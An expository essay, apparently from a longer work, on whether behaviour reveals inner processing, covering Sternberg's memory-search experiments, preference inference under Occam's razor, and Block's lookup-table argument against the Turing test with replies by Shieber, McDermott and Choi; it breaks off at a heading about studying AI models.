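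Evans didn't think speakers believe the axioms. A person who believes a substance is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as avoiding the substance, keeping it from their children, or taking a little every day to build up resistance. A rat that the substance has made sick merely avoids it. In Evans's view, a speaker's state concerning *a* is more like the rat's, because the speaker uses it only to speak and understand the language.

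Michael Dummett wanted to credit speakers with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning without making claims about mechanism. In the 1970s he regarded such a theory as a systematic description of what speakers can do. If a Martian or a robot used the language as people do, he would have said it had the same knowledge, however differently it worked inside. Tsai argues in *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?* that this doesn't explain how knowing the theory lets a speaker know what a particular utterance means. Friedman's example of a billiard player and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a cyclist, in *Knowledge of Language*, raise a similar doubt, since neither person needs to know the equations that describe what they do.

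But Dummett's view doesn't make Evans's two theories equally good. A speaker can understand a new sentence made of familiar words, and the list of 100 meanings gives no reason to expect this. Even someone with no interest in mechanism could prefer the shorter theory for that reason.

### Searching memory

Psychologists have tried to use response times to discover the procedure behind a much simpler ability. In the first of two experiments in Sternberg's (1966) *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, people saw one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit, a warning signal came on, and then a test digit appeared. People pulled one lever if the test digit was among those they had just seen and another if it wasn't. Eight people did 144 trials each and pulled the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time.

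Every extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the average response. If *s* is the number of digits, the time in milliseconds was close to

397 + 38*s*,

or 435 for one digit and 625 for six. In the second experiment people kept the same set of one, two or four digits for many trials, and the slope was almost identical.

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered ones serially, meaning one after another, at about 26 a second. That is around four times as fast as anyone can silently say digits, so the search can't be the silent rehearsal that his subjects reported. The 397 milliseconds would be the time needed for everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever.

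Sternberg also concluded that the search doesn't stop when it finds a match. If it did, people would on average find a match about halfway through the list, and the slope for "yes" would be half the slope for "no". But the two slopes were about equal. He suggested that going through the whole list could be efficient if checking for a match is slow. If a check took 100 milliseconds, comparing all six digits and checking once would take 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds. Checking after every comparison, and stopping at a match, would take an average of 3.5 × 138 = 483 milliseconds.

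The alternative was that people make all the comparisons in parallel, or at the same time. Sternberg ruled out some versions of this idea. If the comparisons all started and finished together, extra digits would not slow the response. If their durations varied independently, the response would have to wait for the slowest comparison, which would tend to take longer as digits were added. But each new digit would then add less time than the one before, and Sternberg calculated that response times could not rise as steeply as they did.

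Sternberg hadn't ruled out parallel comparisons that share a limited capacity. A hose that fills one bucket in 38 seconds will take 228 seconds to fill six, whether it fills them in turn or a splitter divides the water equally among them. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts how he and several other psychologists developed parallel models around 1970 that predict the same straight-line rise in response time as a serial search.

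One such model allows the comparisons to vary randomly in length, as people's presumably do. When *k* comparisons are unfinished, each gets 1/*k* of the capacity. If a single comparison with the full capacity has a probability *v* of finishing in the next millisecond, then each of the *k* has a probability *v*/*k*, and the probability that one of them finishes is

k × (v/k) = v.

The average wait for the next comparison to finish is therefore 1/*v* milliseconds, however many remain. If 1/*v* is 38, a set of *s* items takes 38*s* milliseconds on average. A serial search with the same random variation has the same average and spread of times, so Sternberg could not have distinguished the two by running more trials.

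Some researchers preferred the serial explanation because it seemed simpler. Townsend doubted that it was. With enough practice, people's times in some search tasks hardly increase with the number of items, which is easier to explain by a parallel process gaining capacity than by a serial process becoming parallel. He also thought that psychologists who began by calling the process serial for convenience tended to forget that they hadn't shown it was.

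He recommended experiments that slow down each comparison separately. Imagine that someone has two items in memory and each comparison takes 100 milliseconds, or 150 if the experimenter makes it harder:

| | Neither harder | One harder | Both harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 | 250 | 300 |
| Parallel | 100 | 150 | 150 |

Making the second comparison harder adds another 50 milliseconds to the serial search but no time to the parallel search, because the two delays overlap there. With random variation, it would slow the parallel search, but by less than the first delay did.

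The method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't change how long the other takes. This assumption can fail in a parallel process, as when one hose is divided between two buckets. If we make one bucket larger, either the other has to be filled for longer with only part of the water, or the larger one takes longer to finish with the hose to itself. In both cases, the total time increases by as much as it would if we filled the buckets in turn. A result that looks serial therefore doesn't rule out this kind of parallel process, while a result that looks parallel counts strongly against a simple serial one.

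Psychologists later tried the method on a memory task with two nonsense words, and the results varied between people. One of the five participants seemed to process the words serially throughout, and one seemed to process them in parallel. The other three seemed to process them serially when the test came soon after the words and in parallel when it came later. Averaging the results of all five would have made everyone look serial.

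*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) lists three properties of a process that researchers have often confused with whether it is serial or parallel: when it stops, how much capacity it has, and whether its parts affect one another. Sternberg's straight line depends on all three.

### Pictures and descriptions

In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson made a more general argument about mental images. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same object. For pairs that did, people took about one second to answer if both drawings showed the object at the same angle, and more than four if one was turned by 180 degrees. The time rose steadily in between, as if people were turning a picture in their heads. But a program that stored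 each figure as a list of coordinates and recalculated them in steps of ten degrees would also take longer for larger angles.

Anderson argued that this is always possible. A theory of imagery needs a process *E* that turns a stimulus *s* into an inner representation, a process *T* that changes the representation, and a process *D* that produces a response from it. The response is D(T(E(s))). Let *f* be a translation that pairs each picture with exactly one description, and f⁻¹ the translation back. We can then make a theory that uses only descriptions:

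- E\* encodes the stimulus as *E* does and translates the result with *f*.
- T\* translates back with f⁻¹, applies *T*, and translates again with *f*.
- D\* translates back with f⁻¹ and applies *D*.

Each translation cancels the one before it, so the two theories predict the same responses. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone can't show whether people use pictures or descriptions, though physiological evidence might.

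Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth both published replies in 1979. Pylyshyn objected that Anderson had guaranteed only weak equivalence. A system that translated back and forth at every step would take extra time, which might depend on how complicated the figure was. Anderson's defenders can answer that T\* might be a single fast operation. But then they need to explain why the system has that operation, and the explanation has to fit how the same person does other tasks.

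Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions, found another way to test the picture theory. Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues had asked people to imagine a map of an island and scan from one place on it to another, and people took longer to scan longer distances. Pylyshyn thought they might be imitating what they knew about looking at real maps. When he instead asked people for the compass direction from one imagined place to another, distance didn't affect how long they took. This shows that the original effect didn't come from a fixed property of mental images, though it doesn't prove that the imagined map was a description. Anderson's proof is correct, but other experiments can still test the claims of each actual theory of imagery.

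### What an agent wants

Goals raise a harder problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann worked on machines that would learn what people want by watching them. In Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, an agent has a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. If π is what the agent does in every possible situation, a theory fits whenever

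p(R) = π.

Ann never buys biscuits at the shop, but she always eats the ones on her friend's table. At least four theories fit:

| Ann is | Buying | Not buying | Eating | Refusing | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value |
| Anti-rational | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Doesn't buy and does eat, whatever the values |
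| Easily tempted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher value unless biscuits are in reach |

We can construct the first three theories for any behaviour. We make the agent rational by giving a value of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. We make it anti-rational by reversing the signs of the values and having it choose the worst option. We make it indifferent by putting all the behaviour into the planner. The choice of theory matters to a friend who wants to please Ann. The friend should put out biscuits if Ann is rational and hide them if she is easily tempted.

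More observation doesn't remove the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of a theory's simplicity is the length *K* of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Any theory that fits can generate the behaviour, by applying its planner to its values. That step needs only a few more lines of program, so no theory can be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

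K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − a few lines.

But we can construct the rational, anti-rational and indifferent theories from the behaviour in a few lines each, so they are about as simple as any theory that fits. If we take a sensible theory of Ann, reverse the signs of her preferences and have her choose against them, the result is barely more complex. So we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to avoid biscuits or wants them and constantly fails to get them.

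Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the theory most people would find sensible is more complicated than the odd ones, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their result about the odd theories depends on using a reasonable programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible theory has the shortest description, but only by knowing in advance which theory that was.

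There are good reasons to reject the anti-rational and indifferent theories of Ann, but they come from an idea of what preferences are, not from observing her. Dennett and many other philosophers think something counts as a desire partly because it tends to lead to actions that would satisfy it. If so, a person who frustrates all her supposed desires doesn't have them, and the anti-rational Ann isn't a real possibility. The indifferent theory is suspicious because, if the shortest program for an agent's behaviour works by comparing outcomes and picking the best, it contains preferences even if we call the whole program a planner. These reasons don't settle whether Ann enjoys biscuits and is too mean to buy them, or wants to avoid them and gives in.

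To infer what people want from what they do, we need an assumption about how they fall short of what they want. Researchers often assume that mistakes are random, with the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, if Ann ate the biscuits on nine visits out of ten, eating is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than refusing. But an observer who assumes this will treat every lapse as evidence that she wanted to lapse. If she is easily tempted, seeing more visits will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

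It helps more to assume that Ann's wants are fairly stable and that temptation is strongest when the biscuits are in reach. The friend can then ask her the day before whether to put them out. If she says no but eats them when they appear, she probably wants to avoid them. Without assuming stability, the friend couldn't rule out that her wants had changed overnight. What Ann says about her lapses can also help, if we assume that she is being honest and knows why she does things.

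People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably, and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. The assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

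Looking inside the agent might help, but it requires assumptions of its own. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand he could have would beat hers, but he is playing as if he has it. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that she will lose.

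If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half. That would suggest she wants money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's manner and called when the chance was below one half, she would seem to want Bob. But we would have to know that a certain quantity in her head stood for her chance of winning, and nothing in her brain would be labelled that way. An outside experimenter could instead let Alice see Bob's cards. If she knows she has the better hand and still folds, money probably isn't what she wants, assuming she is acting sensibly.

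### Whether behaviour can show agency

Some researchers think behaviour is inadequate even for deciding whether something is an agent. "Agent" here means more than something that takes in information and acts. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that behaviour can be misleading about what happens inside a system, so anyone who relies on it may mistake imitation for the real thing. They propose three classes of system:

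- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have inner states, so past inputs matter, but the rule for responding is fixed.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity.

They think only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

The examples support a weaker claim than the one drawn from them. The best player at a poker table may lose because of bad cards, so a single game can't establish who is best. But a thousand games probably can, and those are behaviour too. In the other example, simulated agents that try to keep exploring as many courses of action as possible can do as well as agents built to maximise a reward. The explorers' behaviour varies far more, however, so an observer who recorded more than their scores could tell the two apart.

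An experimenter can also test for some of these classes from outside. For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. If she cools the room below 19°C and then lets it warm to 20°C, the heating will be on, but if she warms the room above 21°C and then lets it cool to 20°C, the heating will be off. The same input has different results after different histories, so the thermostat has a memory and isn't in Class I.

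An agent's behaviour may not show whether it belongs to Class II or Class III. The thermostat, for example, might lower both its switching points by half a degree after every hundred times it turns the heating on, stopping after the fourth reduction. We could say that it changes its own rule, which would put it in Class III. We could also describe it by a single fixed table whose states include how many times it has turned the heating on, up to four hundred, which would put it in Class II. Both descriptions give the same response to every possible series of temperatures.

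Opening the thermostat wouldn't by itself resolve this difficulty, though Kagan and colleagues could take the difficulty as proof that behaviour isn't enough. An engineer who found a counter inside would still have to decide whether it was part of the thermostat's memory or part of its rule. She would need a principle for separating the two, perhaps that rules change much more slowly than memories do. With that principle, someone outside could often separate them too, by measuring how quickly the effects of past temperatures appear and how long they last.

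## Whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine might answer every question as sensibly as a person would and still not be intelligent, though most people would probably call it intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people. He defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, and one could be fully intelligent while the other had no intelligence.

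His main target was a view many people had taken from Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing thought a machine that failed the test might still think, but he was willing to treat passing as enough.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. Peter can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold is a hidden infection and he can cough without one. But if he has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency. Block thought intelligence was more like the cold, in that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent.

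### Faking pain and faking intelligence

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an older objection to behaviourism. He imagined a community of "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to wince, groan or do anything else that behaviourists associate with it. If such people are possible, being in pain doesn't require such a tendency. We can also imagine perfect actors who feel nothing but always behave as if they were in pain, so the tendency isn't enough for pain either.

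Only half of this objection works against a behaviourist account of intelligence. An intelligent machine might act stupid because it believed this was in its interest, so a tendency to act intelligently isn't necessary for intelligence. But it is hard to imagine something with no intelligence perfectly pretending to have some. Someone who isn't in pain can work out how a person in pain would behave, but working out what an intelligent person would say in reply to any remark seems to require intelligence.

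Block thought the Chisholm–Geach objection, that no belief or desire leads to particular behaviour by itself, failed here for the same reason. No combination of other mental states seems able to produce thoroughly intelligent behaviour without intelligence. The usual arguments therefore did not refute the behaviourist claim that the right behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, so Block looked for a new one.

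### Disposition and capacity

He began by improving his opponents' position. Turing's test relies on a judge, and judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

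Block doubted that anyone could define a "sensible" reply without using mental terms, but he let the behaviourist assume it could be done, to avoid depending on judges. Intelligence in conversation would then be a disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

This still excludes a paralysed woman who understands everything but can't answer, so Block replaced "disposition" with "capacity". As a first approximation, a disposition is a set of statements of the form

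if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*,

while a capacity is a set of statements of the form

if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*.

The woman has the capacity because she would answer if her muscles worked. The super-super-spartan's counterpart, an intelligent person who always pretends to be stupid, also has it because he would answer sensibly if he wanted to.

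A strict behaviourist might object to mentioning inner states at all, even if physiologists could describe them. Block didn't mind making this concession to his opponents, because he wanted to show that even a capacity for sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence.

### The machine with every answer

People can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one side's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

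The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is over.

A second version saves space by storing a tree, with one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, the tree would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies to cover three turns. Each further turn would need ten times as many new replies as the one before.

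By construction, the machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour. Block nevertheless thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance, and the machine only found it. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) quotes an earlier version of the idea, a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy that a machine with a suitable dictionary of responses would satisfy Turing's definition without thinking in the usual sense.

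A critic might accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. He replied with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop regarding the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

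The comparison isn't exact, because Jones needs the grandmasters to see his moves and respond. No one has to listen to the judge's questions while Block's machine is running, so the machine, unlike a two-way radio, does have the capacity for sensible conversation. Block also denied that borrowing from the programmers made the machine unintelligent. It would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. Real intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles for learning and solving problems. He admitted he couldn't say much more about this richness. But he thought someone could refute a definition of life by showing that it counted paper clips as alive, even without a better definition.

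Block extended the argument from conversation to all behaviour. Suppose Martians' eyes work like film cameras, sending the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The brain could receive only a finite number of different series in an hour, so programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each. If the Martians' other senses worked similarly, a robot with a large enough list could do whatever an intelligent Martian would do.

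### Martians who think differently

Even if intelligence depends on inner processing, that processing need not be like ours. Block agreed that requiring it to be would be "crude human chauvinism". He imagined people trading with Martians, watching their films and writing for their journals, and then discovering that Martian psychology worked quite differently from ours. For example, one species might draw conclusions from English sentences by applying rules to them directly, while the other first translated them into a more logical language. This difference would be no reason to call the Martians unintelligent.

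Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, and it leaves open how many kinds can. Similarly, a teacher might accept any method of solving a problem except copying the answer from someone else.

This reply works, but it also limits what Block's argument can show. An observer doesn't need to discover how a Martian thinks to know whether it is intelligent, as long as there is some way to rule out the wrong kind of processing.

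### Whether the machine's behaviour is good enough

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepted that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. If so, the example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami agreed with Ludwig Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

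This can only be right if something is wrong with how the machine uses language. One candidate is that it knows nothing about what happened after the programmers finished. Block replied that an intelligent person could be just as ignorant, for instance after 25 years on a desert island. Another candidate is that the version with a tree always gives the same answers to the same remarks, so two judges who compared notes might catch it. The programmers could deal with this by treating both interviews as parts of one longer conversation.

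The machine's most obvious fault is that it has no replies once the hour is up. Block answered that programmers could in principle prepare it for a test of any given length, and that people have limits too, since few could keep going for 90 years and nobody could for 500.

A critic might say that people stop only because they get bored, run out of memory or die, and that the part of the mind that handles language could go on indefinitely. Chomsky made a similar claim about sentences too long for anyone to follow. Block was happy to agree, because the critic now had to distinguish a person's language from their memory and motives, which a behaviourist couldn't do. This is a good reply to a narrow behaviourist, but not to someone who offers a black-box explanation, because outside evidence can support such distinctions, as when people use pencil and paper to understand a sentence they couldn't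 follow by ear.

Ben-Yami's diagnosis therefore seems right for any test that goes beyond what the programmers prepared for. On tests they did prepare for, the machine's replies are sensible by definition. If a critic finds a question the machine can't answer, Block can imagine a larger machine that stores a reply.

### How large the table is and where it came from

Block estimated that an hour-long test might involve 100 sentences. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he chose arbitrarily, the machine would need to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

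*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) works out the size of the tree in more detail. Suppose the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time. With 95 letters, digits and other symbols to choose from, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ strings of that length. If the judge has to use mostly common English words, about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages remain. Fifty exchanges would then need around 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ replies, although McDermott gives the figure as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

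The table also has to include pauses. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would become suspicious of a machine that answered both at the same speed.

Programmers could save a little space with tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep", they could store the name separately instead of having a different branch of the tree for every possible name. McDermott doesn't allow this. A few such tricks would hardly reduce a number like 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰. Devising enough of them to make the machine practical would amount to serious research in artificial intelligence, and the result would no longer be obviously stupid.

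He also objects to having people write the table. It would be cheating if an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, and still cheating if a huge team of actors recorded replies to every possible remark just before the judge made one. McDermott thinks recording the whole conversation in advance only lengthens the delay between recording a reply and using it.

He therefore proposes another way to produce the table. Suppose cognitive scientists had written a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. It would read a remark, update its beliefs, reply, and wait for the next remark. Another program could transform this one by creating a separate branch for each possible first remark and working out the reply in advance. It could then do the same for each later remark until it had covered the whole hour. The result would be a list of instructions, each giving the reply to type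 after a particular sequence of remarks. Compilers, which turn programs into a form a computer can run, make similar changes on a much smaller scale to speed programs up.

None of these changes affects the program's replies. If the model of Aunt Bertha was intelligent, McDermott asks, at what point did it stop being intelligent? He sees no plausible answer, and concludes that we can't rule out that the table is intelligent too.

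This conclusion doesn't follow, because many small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is decisive. The way the transformation gets its replies is also a problem. To fill in the table, it has to work out what the model would say at every point in every conversation. If the model thinks when it runs, it does its thinking while the table is being made, and the table only records the results. McDermott rejected tables made from recordings of actors for the same reason.

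Still, McDermott shows that Block's case depends on more than how simple it is to look something up. A simple procedure can use a table that took an enormous amount of thought to produce, and it isn't obvious why we should judge the procedure without the table.

### Proof by questioning

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing Turing's test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a test can provide something almost as good as a guarantee, by showing that the agent has a general capacity for sensible conversation and isn't using a table.

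He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering questions, with a small and known chance of error. Suppose Peter says that two huge networks of dots and lines have different structures, so that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria has no practical way to check this herself. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots, shows Peter the result, and asks which network it came from.

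If Peter is right about the networks and can do the necessary computation, he can answer correctly every time. If they have the same structure, the shuffled version gives him no clue, and he has to guess. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

A judge can reason similarly about conversation. Let *p* be the fraction of all possible series of remarks to which an agent would respond sensibly. Shieber suggests, as an example, that an agent has a general capacity if *p* is more than one half. The judge picks *k* series at random and passes the agent if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them.

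An agent that responds sensibly to exactly half of all series should fail *k*/2 of the tests on average. To pass, it has to fail fewer than *k*/4, which is half the expected number. A standard result called a Chernoff bound states that if the expected number of failures is μ, the chance of getting fewer than (1 − δ)μ is less than e^(−μδ²/2). Here μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2, so

chance of passing by luck < e^(−(k/2)(1/2)²/2) = e^(−k/16).

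An agent with less ability has an even smaller chance.

| Number of tests | Upper limit on the chance of passing by luck |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 500 |
| 300 | about 1 in 140 million |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10²⁷ |

Shieber gives a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 tests, but the formula gives a larger one. He adds that if judges tested as many agents as there are people in the world, they should expect no false positives. That is still true, because the formula gives only an upper limit, and an agent that responds sensibly half the time has less than 1 chance in 10¹⁷ of reaching the 75% pass mark over 300 tests.

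The thresholds affect how many tests the judge needs. If a general capacity required *p* to be more than 80% and the pass mark were 85%, the limit would be e^(−k/160), so the judge would need ten times as many tests for the same assurance.

The formula gives the chance that an agent without the capacity would pass, not the chance that an agent that has passed lacks the capacity. Suppose judges give 100 tests to each of a million machines, only one of which has the capacity. Almost 2,000 of the others might pass, according to the formula. With 1,000 tests each, the distinction stops mattering, because even one of the others would be extremely unlikely to pass.

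### Choosing the questions at random

The calculation assumes that the judge chooses each series of remarks independently, with every possible series equally likely. Judges don't do this, and it would be a bad idea. By McDermott's figures, fewer than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the strings a judge could type consist mostly of common words, and practically all the rest are gibberish. "Sorry, I don't understand" is a sensible reply to gibberish, so under this assumption a program that always gave it would pass with a nearly perfect score.

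The judge could instead choose from the things people are likely to say. The formula still works, but *p* now measures how well the agent does in ordinary conversation. An agent could have a high *p* and still be hopeless at some subject. If 1% of questions involve arithmetic and the agent gets only those wrong, its *p* is 99%. A set of 300 questions has about a 5% chance of including no arithmetic.

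Human judges usually choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Shieber points out that this can greatly reduce the chance of error, because the judge can concentrate on apparent weaknesses. Pfungst discovered how Clever Hans worked by designing tests to find out, rather than by asking random questions. But a judge can also make the test easier, deliberately or not, by sticking to subjects the agent handles well, which researchers call a "cooked demo". Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether this happened, so Shieber thinks the test really convinces only the person asking the questions.

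The judge also has to keep the agent from getting help. Shieber gives a six-line program that can pass two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the grandmasters' moves.

The judge can catch a lookup table, however, without a random sample of all conversation. She could draw 50 words at random from a 10,000-word dictionary, read them out, and ask which came seventeenth. There are 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, and programmers can't guess which ones she is likely to draw. A machine that stored a separate reply for every list would be unimaginably large.

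### Too large for the universe

At a conference in 1978, Daniel Dennett proposed a definition of intelligence that would exclude Block's machine. On this definition, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described avoiding this explosion as the task of intelligence.

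Block replied that anyone who set this condition had conceded his point, because it concerns how the system works inside. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. If it meant avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not satisfy it, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. If it meant postponing the explosion, some version of his machine might satisfy it too.

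Shieber accepts that a condition on inner processing is needed, but thinks behaviour can show whether a system meets it. His version of the condition is that the memory a system needs must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. A lookup table fails this condition, because each additional remark multiplies the number of conversations it has to cover. Even a table that covered only half of them would be half as large, so its size would still grow exponentially.

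If a test is long enough, then, no table that fits in the universe could pass it reliably. Shieber calculates how long this is:

- Physicists think it is impossible to store information in regions smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre.
- The part of the universe that could affect an agent here is no larger than about 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it can hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits. To be safe, Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
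- English text contains about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of *n* characters.
- 2ⁿ reaches 10²⁰⁰ when *n* is about 670, which is around 140 words.

At 200 words a minute, the judge could say this in less than a minute.

The answer hardly depends on the physics, because it uses only the logarithm of the storage limit. Newer theories suggest a limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, or 10⁹⁰ by one estimate, which would reduce the 670 characters to about 400 or 300. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, 800 words would be enough.

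Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that an unlimited table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits holds however finely matter can be divided. But Block also argued that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If being intelligent just meant being able to converse sensibly, even a table too large to exist physically would have to count as intelligent.

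Block and Shieber are answering different questions. Block's machine shows that intelligence isn't the same as the capacity for sensible conversation. Shieber's argument shows that this difference gives a judge almost no reason to doubt a real agent that has passed a well-designed test. Similarly, a fever isn't the same as a high thermometer reading, but a doctor with a good thermometer can usually ignore the difference.

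Ruling out a lookup table doesn't prove that the agent is intelligent. A short program could pick out the seventeenth word in a list, and Block thought a collection of small tables and tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well in conversation as many people do. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and allows that some other argument might show that passing the test isn't sufficient.

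Block himself imagined a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It wouldn't need a table, and it could simulate a year with the same equations as an hour. Block suggested that such a machine wouldn't be doing philosophy when it imitated you doing philosophy, but he admitted he hadn't given a full argument. He made a similar suggestion about machines that simulated your neurons or your psychology. Shieber reports that Block has since said the claim about simulating a person went too far.

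### Tables and procedures

In his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also argued that a program's size matters. For any fixed length of conversation, a table of suitable replies exists as a mathematical object. Someone who says that no program could ever converse like a person must therefore mean either that no program of reasonable size could, or that behaving like a person isn't enough for intelligence.

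Aaronson also considered the idea that a program of reasonable size might be conscious or intelligent even if an exponentially large table with the same behaviour wasn't. The difference would then depend on how each one's size grows with the length of the conversation. He found this interesting but was reluctant to endorse it.

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) defines a system as memorising if its description gets longer as it produces more answers. The system knows a subject if a description of fixed length can produce an unlimited number of different answers.

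His main example is multiplication. A table of all products up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries, which at 7 bits each takes 70,000 bits. (This is too low, since the larger products need up to 14 bits.) The method taught in schools needs only a table up to 10 × 10, which takes 700 bits, and perhaps another 100 bits of rules for carrying and lining up digits. With these 800 bits, it can produce every answer in the larger table and multiply numbers of any length.

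Within the range of the larger table, the two systems give the same answers. But an examiner can tell them apart with one question from outside that range. If she suspects the agent has a bigger table, she can use bigger numbers. A table for all pairs of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, and she can type two such numbers in a few seconds.

Choi also argues that any finite rulebook for conversation must contain procedures and not only stored answers, because there are infinitely many sums that someone could ask about. This doesn't apply to Block's machine, which has to answer only the finite number of sums that a judge can type in an hour. Against that machine, Choi argues, as Shieber does, that the table would be too large to store. Even a table of 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about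 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Choi's definition isn't behaviourist. He considers a family of electronic circuits that each correctly add numbers up to a certain length, and concludes that they compute sums without knowing addition, because longer numbers need larger circuits. By his definition, a short program that gives the same sums over that range does know addition.

Choi has to idealise, like Block's critic who said that people could in principle converse forever. A person who knows how to multiply can't multiply two numbers of a million digits each in their head, and would run out of paper if the numbers were long enough. Choi therefore counts the length of the rules but not the paper or other working memory that someone uses to apply them. A theorist can justify this distinction from the outside, by showing that people make fewer mistakes when they have more paper. But a theorist who draws it attributes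 rules to the person as well as answers, which a narrow behaviourist can't accept.

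## Studying AI models from the outside

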